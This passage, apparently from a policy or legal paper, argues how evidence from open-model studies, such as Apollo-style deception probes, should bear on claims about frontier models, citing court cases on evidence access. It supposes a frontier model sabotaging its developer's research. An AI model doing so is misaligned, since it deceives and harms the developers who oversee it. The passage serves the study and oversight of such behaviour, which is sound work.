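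A harder problem is that the Supreme Court did not say when a gap is "too great". Judges reached opposite results in the Parlodel cases, and the EU Code's "material" and "negligible" are no more exact. But researchers can sometimes estimate the size of a gap from earlier attempts to apply a result to other models. Among the 31 open models, the lowest balanced accuracy for the Apollo-style probe was 0.64. If a frontier model were a random draw from the same population, the chance that its probe would do worse than all 31 would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. It is not a random draw, so the real chance is uncertain, but the calculation separates what the data establish from the assumption a critic should question. Researchers could test that assumption by publishing predictions for new models before anyone fits a probe to them.

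Exclusion can also waste evidence that is weak but useful. Researchers can avoid this by giving a weak result less weight, and even courts sometimes allow such evidence with a warning. *State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. Nobody had validated it on people in Wisconsin. The state's supreme court let judges consider its scores when sentencing, but required a written warning about this and other limitations. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) points out that even with the warning, the defendant could not find out whether those limitations had affected his own score.

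A warning of danger can justify action on thinner evidence than an assurance of safety can. Suppose a study of open models suggests a 10% chance that a frontier model would sabotage its developer's research. A reliable check costs $1 million, and undetected sabotage would cost $50 million. Without the check, the expected loss is $5 million, so the developer should pay for it. The same estimate would not justify announcing that the model is a saboteur, or releasing it unchecked because it probably isn't one. But the 10% figure is itself a conclusion about the frontier model, and whoever offers it has to support it like any other conclusion. Otherwise anyone could demand expensive precautions by inventing a probability.

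Samwald and colleagues make a similar distinction between claims of risk and claims of safety. Under their precautionary principle, companies should consider extrapolated research trends when identifying risks. But a company that wants to use one model's safety as evidence of another's must meet the much stricter conditions for a similarly safe model.

This also affects who should lose when the evidence is inadequate. Joiner lost because he was the plaintiff and could not prove his case, although nobody had shown that PCBs were harmless to him. If the same default applied to the release of AI models, a company could release a dangerous model because few people had studied it. The Code reverses the default, so a company that signs it may go ahead only after determining that the risks are acceptable, and has to explain why. The duty to justify an extrapolation is worth borrowing from *Joiner*,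 and it applies equally to a critic's warning and a company's assurance. But the rule that a plaintiff without proof loses was designed for lawsuits over past injuries, and there is no good reason to apply it to decisions about future risks.

The most serious objection is that if outsiders must produce evidence about a frontier model's activations, the developer can defeat any criticism by keeping those activations private. Cen and colleagues describe this problem in court cases about AI and other automated systems, where a party has to show why it needs evidence but often cannot do so without seeing it. They call this the privatization of proof. Developers usually have better access to the model, its data, its documentation and its usage logs, and more expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure.

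Their clearest example is TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. In 2015, a California court refused to let a defendant's lawyers examine its source code, partly because published studies had already validated the program. In 2021, a New Jersey court let the defense examine the code in *State v. Pickett*, noting that the program's own developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies cited in its support. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the code, and the courts refused to order it in 21.

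The defence in *Pickett* also argued from one system to another, citing FST, a DNA program that uses the same general method as TrueAllele. An audit of FST's code had found an undisclosed design choice that could exaggerate the evidence of guilt. This didn't prove that TrueAllele had the same flaw, but it was a good reason to let the defence check. Similarly, a finding about an open-weight model may be too weak to support a conclusion about a frontier model but strong enough to justify a request to test that model.

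A developer can allow such a test without handing over the parameters. Cen and colleagues argue that one form of access can often replace another. The developer could, for example, run an outside researcher's code on its model and return only the probe's scores. Work done on machines the developer provides can be lost, however, as happened when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over its training data. OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines to search the data, and partway through, the programs and search results on one of them were lost. The *Times* had put more than 150 hours into the search, and each side blamed the other. An outside researcher would need to keep her own copy of the results. She would also need to include some answers whose labels only she knew, to check whether the developer had run the test properly.

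If a developer refuses access to its model, the outsider's conclusion about that model remains unproven, because a lack of access is not evidence of what tests of the model would have shown. But a developer that says the open-model result does not apply to its own model is also making a claim about that model. The developer has the activations that could settle the question, and it should have to produce results from them before anyone accepts its claim.
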